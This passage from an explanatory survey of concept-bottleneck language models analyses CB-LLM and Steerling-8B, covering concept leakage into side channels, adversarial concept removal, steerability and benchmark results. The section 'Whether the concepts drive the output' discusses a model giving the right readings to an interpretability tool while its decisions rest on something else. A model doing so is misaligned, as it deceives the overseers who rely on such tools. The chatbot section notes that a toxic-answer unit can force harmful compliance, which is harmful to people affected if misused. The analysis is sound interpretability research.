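To test the design on photographs of faces, they took generated images in which a classifier did not detect an attribute, switched the attribute on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. The complete version of one generator succeeded only 25.6% of the time, though the best conventional method for the same kind of generator succeeded 9.2% of the time. The generator's rate fell to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the side channel and 11.0% without the concept loss. Removing the side channel also made the images much less realistic. Their distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, rose to 44.1, compared with 8.2 to 9.3 for the complete models.

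The orthogonality loss is also insufficient, because perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. Suppose the vector for "sports" is (1, 0) in sports reports and (−1, 0) in other news, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) in sports reports and (0, −1) in other news. Their cosine similarity is always zero, so the loss is at its minimum, but the unnamed vector still shows whether the text is a sports report.

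Ismail and colleagues tested only images and noted that it is less clear what the concepts should be for text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the same three losses to a model of protein sequences. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed methods for images that need fewer resources and avoid training a generator from scratch.

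### When a model bypasses its named units

A side channel creates a new problem because the model may rely on it for everything. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a classifier whose side channel contains the class label itself. The classifier's last step is linear and easy to read, but it shows only that one unnamed unit determined the answer.

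The Sidechannel Independence Score measures reliance on the side channel by counting how many predictions stay the same when the side channel's output is replaced with something that doesn't depend on the input. Image classifiers trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even when the concepts contained all the information the task required. Penalising the difference between predictions with and without the side channel raised the score and made the classifiers respond more to interventions.

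Debot and Marra also point out that removing concept information from a side channel doesn't stop a model from relying on whatever else the side channel contains. A classifier with a good concept list can aim for little or no reliance on the side channel, but a text generator can't, because four news-topic scores aren't enough to choose the next word. The realistic goal is for the named units to control the topic while the side channel handles grammar, names and everything else.

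### Two parallel layers and five losses

CB-LLM's text generator tries to enforce this division. Sun and colleagues use the pretrained model Llama3-8B as the backbone and add two layers that both read its hidden state. One produces a score for each of k concepts and sets negative scores to zero, as in their classifier. The other produces the unnamed values of the side channel. The model joins the two lists into one final state, from which a linear layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If c stands for the concept scores and u for the side channel's values, the logits are

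ℓ = Wc + Vu + b

where W and V are the two groups of weights. Each concept's contribution to a token is still its score times a fixed weight. For the news and encyclopedia models, Sun and colleagues list the ten meaningful tokens with the strongest connection to each concept, and these are closely related to the concept's name. The term Vu has no such labels.

The classifier learned its concepts first and its final layer afterwards, but the generator learns everything at once. The total loss adds up five terms:

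- The concept loss trains the concept scores to identify the text's concept label.
- The token loss trains the whole model to predict the next token, as in ordinary language modelling.
- An elastic-net penalty, as in the classifier, applies to the weights in W.
- The detection loss trains a separate linear classifier to work out the concept label from the side channel.
- The negative entropy loss trains the side channel to make that classifier's guess uniform.

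The penalty applies to W but not V. If both layers contain the topic, the model can get it from the side channel without adding to the penalty. The first three terms alone may therefore lead the model to underuse its named units, and the other two terms have to counteract this.

### Removing the concept from the side channel

The last two losses form an adversarial pair, since the linear classifier and the side channel train against each other. The classifier turns the side channel's values into a probability p_j for each concept, and the negative entropy loss is

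Σ_j p_j log p_j

With the four AG News topics, a classifier that is certain of its answer gives a loss of 0. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give −0.59, and four equal probabilities give the minimum, −1.39. Pushing the classifier toward wrong answers would be less effective. With two concepts, if the classifier is always wrong, one can recover the label by reversing its answer.

If the side channel no longer carries information about the topic, predicting sports words in sports reports still lowers the token loss, but the model has to use the sports unit to do so. Sun and colleagues discard the linear classifier after training, so it adds no computation when the model generates text.

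Because the two terms are added together, the side channel can help choose between "goalkeeper" and "quarterback" without revealing that the topic is sports. For example, one unnamed value could raise the logits of both "goalkeeper" and "senator", and the concept scores could then decide between those two. But pairing unrelated words like this is an awkward way to organise a vocabulary, so the side channel may well still carry some information about the topic.

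### Steering the generated text

Sun and colleagues tested the generator on the same four datasets as their classifier, limiting the three larger ones to 100,000 texts. They used the dataset labels as concepts, so the model for film reviews has only two concepts, "positive" and "negative".

The model was steered by setting the target concept's score to 100 and all the others to 0. It then generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier classified the text. Steerability is the share of generated texts assigned to the target class. Concept accuracy is how often the most active unit matches the label of an existing text.

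| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steerability expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Steerability without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Steerability with adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Concept accuracy without adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept accuracy with adversarial training | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |

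The chance level is one divided by the number of concepts when each concept is the target equally often, even if the judge is biased. If the model ignored the intervention and the judge labeled every AG News text "sports", its label would still match the target for the quarter of the texts that were meant to be about sports.

Without adversarial training, steerability was 0.57 on SST2, just above the chance level of 0.50. It was twice chance on AG News and about three times chance on DBpedia, though still low there at 0.21. Sun and colleagues describe these results as "close to the random generation", which is fair for SST2 but too strong for Yelp and AG News. The named units had some influence in every case, though much less than one would want.

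Adversarial training raises steerability by 0.25 to 0.55 but hardly changes concept accuracy. Without it, the DBpedia units correctly classified existing texts 99.3% of the time, but setting them by hand produced text in the intended category only 21% of the time. The model was therefore generating text largely without using the units, which measuring concept accuracy alone would not have shown.

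The method also works with other backbones, though less consistently. With Llama2-13B, steerability ranges from 0.86 to 0.93. With Mistral-7B, it is between 0.82 and 0.85 on three datasets but only 0.62 on AG News.

Sun and colleagues don't compare CB-LLM with simpler ways of steering, such as asking an ordinary language model for a sports report or fine-tuning it on texts that begin with a topic label. Their table gives the black-box model's steerability as "No", although either method could steer it. The results show that the named units can control the topic, but not whether they control it better than a prompt would.

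The test conditions are also favourable. The model generates text without a prompt, so no earlier text conflicts with the intervention, whereas a real user might start with a paragraph about an election and then turn up the "sports" concept. A text of 100 tokens is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The concepts are broad and few, and the model trained on thousands of examples of each. Sun and colleagues say sentence-embedding scores could replace the dataset labels, which would allow narrower concepts such as "overpriced", but they don't test this for generation. Bing and Shao (2026) add in *The Illusion of Control* that each dataset tests only one attribute at a time, so a combination such as a negative review of an Italian restaurant remains untested.

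### What a score of 100 implies

The concept loss treats the scores as logits. If the other three AG News scores are zero, a score of 6 gives the right concept a probability above 99%, and raising it further barely reduces the loss. A score of 100 is therefore probably far above what the model produces on ordinary text.

Suppose the sports unit has a weight of 0.04 for "team" and zero for "the" and "minister". These invented logits show its effect on the next token:

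| Token | From the side channel | Total with sports at 6 | Total with sports at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| minister | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| team | 3.0 | 3.24 | 7.0 |

A score of 100 makes "team" about 55 times as likely, relative to "minister", as it would be with the unit off, compared with only 1.27 times for a score of 6. If the weight were 0.4, a score of 100 would add 40 to the logit and the model would write almost nothing but "team". The weights for topic words must therefore be fairly small for steered text to be readable, but small weights also mean that the named units contribute little to each token when nobody is steering.

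A small push can still have a large effect over a whole text, because every generated token becomes part of the input. Once the model has written "team", the backbone's hidden states also make sports words more likely. A model can therefore be highly steerable even if its named units explain only a small part of each ordinary prediction. Sun and colleagues don't report typical scores or how much of a token's logit comes from the concepts, so the size of that part is unknown.

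### Does the text get worse?

To measure the quality of the generated text, Sun and colleagues use perplexity, as calculated by the original Llama3-8B. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(token i | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 13 means that Llama3's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 13 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more natural text.

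| Generator | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama3 (black-box model) | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

CB-LLM's perplexity is 37% higher than the black-box model's on SST2, 97% higher on Yelp and 46% higher on AG News, but 9% lower on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues argue that such differences don't matter, because text that isn't fluent can quickly reach a perplexity of around 500.

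The argument is partly right. The black-box model's own perplexity varies from 6.6 to 84.7 depending on the dataset, so a perplexity of 40 isn't good or bad in itself. The short sentences in SST2 are harder to predict than typical restaurant reviews. A model that repeats one phrase over and over also has low perplexity, so low perplexity isn't always a good sign.

But broken text reaching a perplexity of 500 doesn't show that 13.0 is as good as 6.6. Perplexity is an exponential, so ratios matter more than differences. On Yelp, Llama3 gives CB-LLM's tokens a typical probability of 7.7%, compared with 15.1% for the black-box model's tokens. Halving the probability of every token is a considerable change in a text of 100 tokens. Across three backbones and four datasets, CB-LLM has the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons, whereas noise should favour each model about equally often. The median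 ratio is 1.47.

The bottleneck therefore seems to make the generated text moderately worse. Adversarial training doubles the perplexity on SST2 but raises it by only 2% to 7% on the other datasets, so most of the gap on Yelp and AG News must come from other parts of the design or training. Sun and colleagues don't report readers' ratings, which would show whether the difference is noticeable. They also don't report how well each model predicts real text it hasn't seen, which is the usual way to measure a language model's perplexity. Nor do they make clear whether the texts in their perplexity test were steered. If the texts weren't steered, the figures don't include any damage from setting a score to 100.

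### What may remain in the side channel

As Sun and colleagues reason, the linear classifier will fail once the side channel contains no information about the concept, but it can also fail while the information is still there.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this with an earlier kind of network. They trained it to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversarial classifier tried to identify the author's race, using labels the researchers had inferred from dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network had been trained without an adversary, a classifier reached 64.5%, so the method removed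 much of the information but not all.

One likely reason is that the network only has to get past the current adversary. It can encode the information in a way that this adversary doesn't detect but a new classifier can. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and several adversaries at once, which helped but didn't solve the problem. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for biological data.

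CB-LLM's adversary is also weaker than theirs because it is linear. Suppose the side channel has two values that are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. In sports reports the two signs match, and in business reports they differ. Under the detection loss, a linear classifier does best by giving both topics a probability of 50% for every text. The negative entropy loss is then at its minimum, even though the two signs together determine the topic.

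The final layer is linear too, but it can use this hidden information because it computes many logits at once. If the two values are a and b, it could give four words these logits:

| Word | Logit | When a = 1 and b = 1 | When a = 1 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | a + b | 2 | 0 |
| coach | −a − b | −2 | 0 |
| shares | a − b | 0 | 2 |
| profit | −a + b | 0 | −2 |

After the softmax, the two sports words have a combined probability of 79% when the signs match, and the two business words have a combined probability of 79% when the signs differ. The side channel would therefore set the topic without the named units, even though the adversarial classifier had failed to predict the topic from it.

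Other research on removing concepts from hidden states has run into the same difficulty. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept after linear methods have removed it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) proposes a method that better withstands such classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether a property is gone or just harder to recover, and offers an autoencoder with theoretical guarantees that hold only under stated conditions.

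The steerability results are good evidence that adversarial training makes CB-LLM rely more on its named units, but they don't show that the side channel is free of the concepts. One could test this by freezing the trained generator and fitting a new nonlinear classifier to predict the concepts from the side channel. Elazar and Goldberg ran this kind of test on their network, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

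### A chatbot with four concept units

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B as a chatbot with four named units, using the datasets ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat. Two units detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the answer is benign or toxic. The request units are computed token by token, so an operator can see which words activate the unit for harmful requests. In one example, these words are "kill" and "people", and the operator can then switch on the unit for a benign answer.

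Separate units for the request and the answer make sense, because a chatbot should be able to recognise a harmful request without giving a harmful reply. On the test set, the chatbot classified requests with an accuracy of 0.9996, or about four errors in 10,000. Its steerability was 0.9137, so about 9% of the answers didn't follow the intervention.

The near-perfect detection may not carry over to other requests. If most harmful requests came from one dataset and most benign ones from the other, the units could be relying partly on differences in style between the datasets. Sun and colleagues don't give results for each dataset separately, or for requests disguised to avoid detection.

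The steerability score also combines safety failures, where the operator asked for a benign answer and got a toxic one, with harmless failures, where the operator asked for a toxic answer and got a benign one. If steering toward each kind of answer was equally common, the rate of safety failures could be anywhere from zero to about 17%. The toxic-answer unit is itself a risk, because anyone who can set the scores can use it to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests.

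## Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained with concepts

CB-LLM's text generator has at most 14 named concepts, which Sun and colleagues added to a pretrained model. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from scratch with 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues argue that concept training is most effective while a model's representations are forming, since fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B's weights in February 2026 and a technical report in June. The company made the measurements itself, but others can check many of them using the public weights.

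### How Atlas labels the training data

Pretraining with concepts requires concept labels for more than a trillion tokens. Guide Labs' *Atlas*, a post about the company's labelling system of the same name, argues that existing labelled lists, made for tasks such as sentiment or toxicity, are too narrow for a mixture of web text, code, mathematics and science. Atlas builds its own list from the text in three stages:

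1. Atlas splits 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1 gives each chunk 10 to 15 tags for its subject, purpose and tone. A passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game gets "video-games", "how-to" and "technical", among others.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fall together. Mistral rates how coherent each group is, and Atlas drops about 17,000 groups with low ratings. Mistral then names the rest, and Atlas merges near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remain.
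3. A smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and then labels the whole training corpus, which has about 11 billion chunks.

Most of the concepts describe content, and 38% of the list falls under science. About 125 concepts cover tone, demographic groups and alignment. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark the words that express the concept.

The labels are noisy. Mistral rated their relevance to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak connection and 3 a moderate one. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learns from, only 2.94. Mistral had written the tags and concept names it rated. People who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher, so Mistral's scores don't seem to have been too high, but the samples of tags and concepts covered only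 50 chunks each.

In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) released a dataset made with an improved version of Atlas. It has 16,790 concepts and about 10 billion tokens. Because the dataset is public, outsiders can inspect labels of this kind directly.

### How people rated the concepts

Because Mistral names the concepts, a group of loosely related tags could get a fluent name that doesn't correspond to anything people recognise. Madsen and colleagues tested for this with lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept. They rank each word w by its lift for the concept c:

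lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "goalkeeper" is 200 times as frequent in chunks labelled "football" as in the whole corpus, its lift is 200.

Nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They proposed a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several names fit the word list, without knowing where the names came from.

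| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral, for this concept | 3.98 |
| Another person, for this concept | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |

The raters clearly preferred names written for the concept to names borrowed from related concepts, and they somewhat preferred Mistral's names to other people's. Mistral had an advantage in the second comparison because it saw 50 to 100 tags when it chose a name, while the people had only the word list. The results are good evidence that Mistral's names usually aren't arbitrary. But 44% of the ratings in the first round were 3 or lower, so many concepts may be vague or need expert knowledge to recognise. The study also didn't test whether the chunks labelled with a concept contain it.

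### Filling in masked tokens

Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion, unlike most language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore them. The model works in blocks of 64 tokens with block-causal attention, so each position can use information from all earlier blocks and from its whole block, including later tokens. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats until the block is full.

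Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans a phrase, and masked diffusion lets the model work on several tokens at once. The model also learns to handle missing words, which helps measure how much a word in the prompt matters. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs tested it on ordinary next-token models too.

### Splitting the hidden state

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. Two small networks read the hidden state h. One gives a score k_i between 0 and 1 to each of the 33,732 known concepts, whose names come from Atlas. The other gives a score u_j to each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and acquire their meaning during training. Each concept also has a learned vector, K_i or U_j. The module multiplies the vectors by their scores and adds them up:

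k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i
û = Σ_j u_j U_j

The residual ε is the part of h that these two sums miss:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε. Because this layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits into three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two parts split into one term per concept, such as k_i (K_i · W_y). At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual. The unknown concepts and the residual form the side channel.

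Suppose the model is filling in a word in a restaurant review and h is (3, 2). The known concept "restaurant prices" has a score of 0.9 and the vector (2, 1). One unknown concept has a score of 0.5 and the vector (1, 2). The output vector for the word "bill" is (1, 0.5).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit of "bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Unknown: 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.00 |
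| Residual: the rest of h | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.75 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

Setting the price score to zero while holding the residual fixed lowers the logit to 1.75, as predicted in the table. But if the module recalculated the residual after the change, the residual would grow to (2.5, 1.0) and the logit would stay at 4.00.

The three parts always add up to h because the residual makes up any difference. When the model runs normally, the output layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without the module. The sum would be exact even with the wrong concept vectors. If the vector for "restaurant prices" were (−1, 1), the concept would contribute −0.45 and the residual 3.45, and the total would still be 4.00. Evidence that the concepts matter therefore has to come from how little the residual contributes, since the sum is exact either way.

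*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without a residual. The output layer received only k̂ + û, so the concepts formed a true bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy without the residual levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the loss is substantial, and Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

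### What training rewards

Madsen and colleagues train the transformer and the concept module together. They add up four losses with equal weight:

- The token loss trains the model to restore masked tokens.
- The concept loss trains the known concepts' scores to match the chunk's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts, which shrinks the residual.
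- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones.

The concept loss has to compare scores for individual tokens with a label for a whole chunk. It combines a concept's scores k_t at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give a chunk score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.856, whichever token has the 0.8. The concept loss therefore doesn't teach the model where in a chunk a concept occurs, and a complaint about prices could produce a high score on a comma. Guide Labs adds up concept contributions over whole chunks, which makes the exact position less important.

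Like CB-LLM's linear adversary, the independence loss can miss information that the unknown concepts carry in a nonlinear form.

Training also uses dropout to randomly remove some of the residual, at a rate of 10% during pretraining and 30% later, so the model can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, the output layer at first receives the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors instead of the predicted k̂. From the middle of pretraining, it receives this sum half the time, and by the end of mid-training, a shorter second stage with more mathematics and code, it always receives k̂. When Madsen and colleagues phased out the labels completely during a smaller model's pretraining, the words that the concept vectors promote matched the concepts' names much less well, averaging about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

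### How much of a prediction comes from concepts

Guide Labs tracks interpretability with four metrics. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss, measured on text that the model hasn't seen. For known concept alignment, Mistral looks at the tokens that a concept vector promotes most and rates how well they match the concept's name, from 1 to 5. The fourth metric, concept contribution, measures how much of a logit comes from concepts:

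concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The metric is 81% in the restaurant example. It drops to 30% with the wrong vector for "restaurant prices", so it can reveal a decomposition that is exact but useless.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports a concept contribution of over 84%. Madsen and colleagues report 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer users' requests. The residual's share is therefore about 11% to 15%.

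These figures combine the known and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much comes from concepts named in advance. That share could be much smaller, because labels for whole chunks give little help in choosing individual words.

The metric can also overstate the concepts' importance when large contributions cancel. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, but removing the residual would halve the logit from 2 to 1.

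The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' test of the labelling model, each chunk had about eight predicted concepts. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting known concepts is more informative. AUC is the probability that an example with the concept scores higher than one without it. The 96.2% is a strong result, but if the test labels also came from Atlas, it partly measures agreement with another model.

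### The scaling study

A concept module that works in a small model might cost more or become less interpretable in a large one. To find out, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of four compute budgets per family, they trained several model sizes and estimated which would have the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve of the form

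lowest loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of compute and b measures how quickly the loss falls.

They describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute. The small models' listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²², is included.

The fitted slopes differ with and without the module, although Madsen and colleagues conclude that it adds a small, fixed offset to the loss and, in a summary of the report, describe the slopes as the same. Adding concepts raises the slope, b, from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. With 100 times the compute, a diffusion model's loss would fall by 22% without concepts and 28% with them, so the gap between the two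 would shrink.

That trend probably won't continue. The concept list has the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think this overhead makes the smallest concept models unusually weak, which exaggerates the improvement with size. The study is good evidence that the performance gap between concept models and black-box models didn't grow over the range tested. It doesn't measure the gap at eight billion parameters, because it has no black-box model trained on the same data with as much compute as Steerling-8B.

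A more flexible curve, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, making perplexity about 12% worse than predicted. The forecast is still fairly good, given that Steerling-8B's training budget was about 250 times the largest used for the small models.

All four interpretability metrics improved with compute in both families with concepts. The table compares the measured values for the mid-trained Steerling-8B with two forecasts, one based only on total compute and the other on model size and the number of training tokens.

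| Metric | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 91.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

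Both forecasts are fairly close for concept contribution and alignment. For the independence loss, the forecast from compute is too high and the other is far too low. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B did better than forecast on this metric, but that is true only of the forecast from compute.

The improvement with scale is encouraging but partly expected, because two of the four metrics are also training losses, which are usually lower in larger models. The reconstruction loss also encourages a third metric, concept contribution, to be high. Alignment is the least tied to the training objective, since none of the pretraining losses directly links a concept vector to particular words. It improved mainly with the number of training tokens, while the two losses improved mainly with model size, so no single way of dividing a compute budget is best for all four metrics. In the earlier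 study by Ismail and colleagues, concept detection stayed about the same across model sizes, and only the separation between parts of the hidden state improved.

More training didn't always help within a single run either. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked more and more of the text, combined with less use of the correct labels. Mid-training partly reversed the rise, but instruction tuning then raised the independence loss to its highest value in the table. The concept contribution also rose during instruction tuning, so the model relied more on its concepts while its known and unknown concepts overlapped more.

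### Benchmarks

Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 processors. Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. GSM8K, one of the seven benchmarks, consists of school mathematics problems. The last column averages the other six benchmarks.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
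|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B 6.2 points, or about 11%, below them. This roughly supports Guide Labs' claim that the model comes within about 10% of its peers on average. The company also says Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable compute budgets, but LLaDA, another diffusion model, scores ten points higher with about twice the compute.

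Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, and without that benchmark it has the lowest average of the seven models. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training, which included a large collection of mathematics texts. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five similarly tuned models.

These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can perform as well as some older open models, but they can't isolate how much the module reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and compute. Direct comparisons between small models with and without concepts are better evidence of the module's effect. Ismail and colleagues, for example, found that the accuracy curves almost overlapped at three sizes in each of two families.

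### Concepts learned without labels

The unknown concepts have no names when training ends. To find out what one represents, Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) multiplies its vector by the output vector of every token and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. One concept promotes British spellings. Another groups words for "you" in six languages, and others cover spelled-out numbers, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. Few people would list these as topics, but a model needs to track such features to predict text well.

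Most known concepts have a coherence score of about 0.35 to 0.45, calculated from the model's representations, while most unknown ones score about 0.20 to 0.30. A language model that saw each concept's top tokens and name rated both groups similarly, at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for clarity and 5 to 7 for usefulness. The unknown concepts therefore seem less well defined than the known ones, but they aren't just noise.

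Each name describes the words that a concept promotes, and these may differ from the texts that activate it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "centre" could be active throughout British newspaper articles or only where a word has two spellings. Checking the texts where the concept scores high would distinguish these cases.

The unknown concepts also can't be fully separate from one another, because Guide Labs saves parameters by building all 101,196 of their vectors from 256 shared directions. The sum of these vectors, û, therefore always lies in a concept subspace of at most 256 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. In a smaller model, sharing directions this way lowered the concept contribution from about 90% to 80%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

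### Whether the concepts drive the output

Training a model on concept labels carries a familiar AI safety risk that the model may learn to produce the right readings on an inspection tool while its decisions depend on something else. The concept loss rewards Steerling-8B for accurate concept scores, but even if those scores are accurate, its word predictions could still depend on something else.

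The decomposition provides a partial answer. Unlike a probe's output, Steerling-8B's concept scores determine vectors with a known contribution to every logit. The residual's share is only 11% to 15%, whereas it would be close to 100% if those vectors contributed nothing. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the lower accuracy of models trained without a residual, because Steerling-8B had one available during training.

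This evidence applies to the known and unknown concepts together. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to fill whatever gap the known ones leave, so k̂ + û could come close to h even if the known concepts contributed little. Removing û instead of the residual would show how much the model can do with its named concepts. It would also help to compare the model with one trained on shuffled concept labels. If that model's concept contribution were just as high, the figure would be weak evidence that the concepts match their names. Steering tests individual named concepts more directly.

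Leakage can occur even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender.

Even more of the computation happens before the concept module. Suppose the model fills in "overpriced" in a restaurant review, and the decomposition shows that "restaurant prices" contributed most. The transformer's 32 layers have already produced h, which determines every logit, before the module calculates any concept scores. The price score may be high simply because h already makes words about prices likely. In that case, the concept describes the kind of word the model is about to write without explaining why the model produces it. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say that their definition of inherent interpretability doesn't require the whole model to be understandable.

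Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation. One is Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method that gradually changes a prompt token's vector from the mask to the actual word and adds up the effect on a logit. Ismail and colleagues also apply it to concept scores, so a user can see which words in the prompt raised the score for "restaurant prices". Madsen and colleagues argue that the mask makes a good starting point because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. Training includes only complete masks and complete words, though they also describe the steps in between as states the model was trained on. Even an accurate result would show which words influenced a concept score, but not how the 32 layers turned them into that score.

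The other method retrieves training passages by their similarity to an output. The release post says these passages drove the output, but the technical report makes a weaker claim. A passage can closely resemble an output without having influenced it.

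## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

A concept score can be part of an exact sum, as in Steerling-8B, and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. The score may carry extra information that helps the prediction, which is called leakage, or it may detect the concept badly. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because several image datasets have concept annotations. The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to language models, but several of the arguments depend only on the architecture, so they also apply to text.

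### How decimals can carry the class

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a restaurant review is positive, and its only concepts are "about the food" and "about the service". Every review is about one or the other, and neither concept is related to whether the diner was satisfied. After joint training, the scores could look like this:

| Review | Label | "about the food" | "about the service" | Sum |
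|---|---|---|---|---|
| praises the pasta | positive | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
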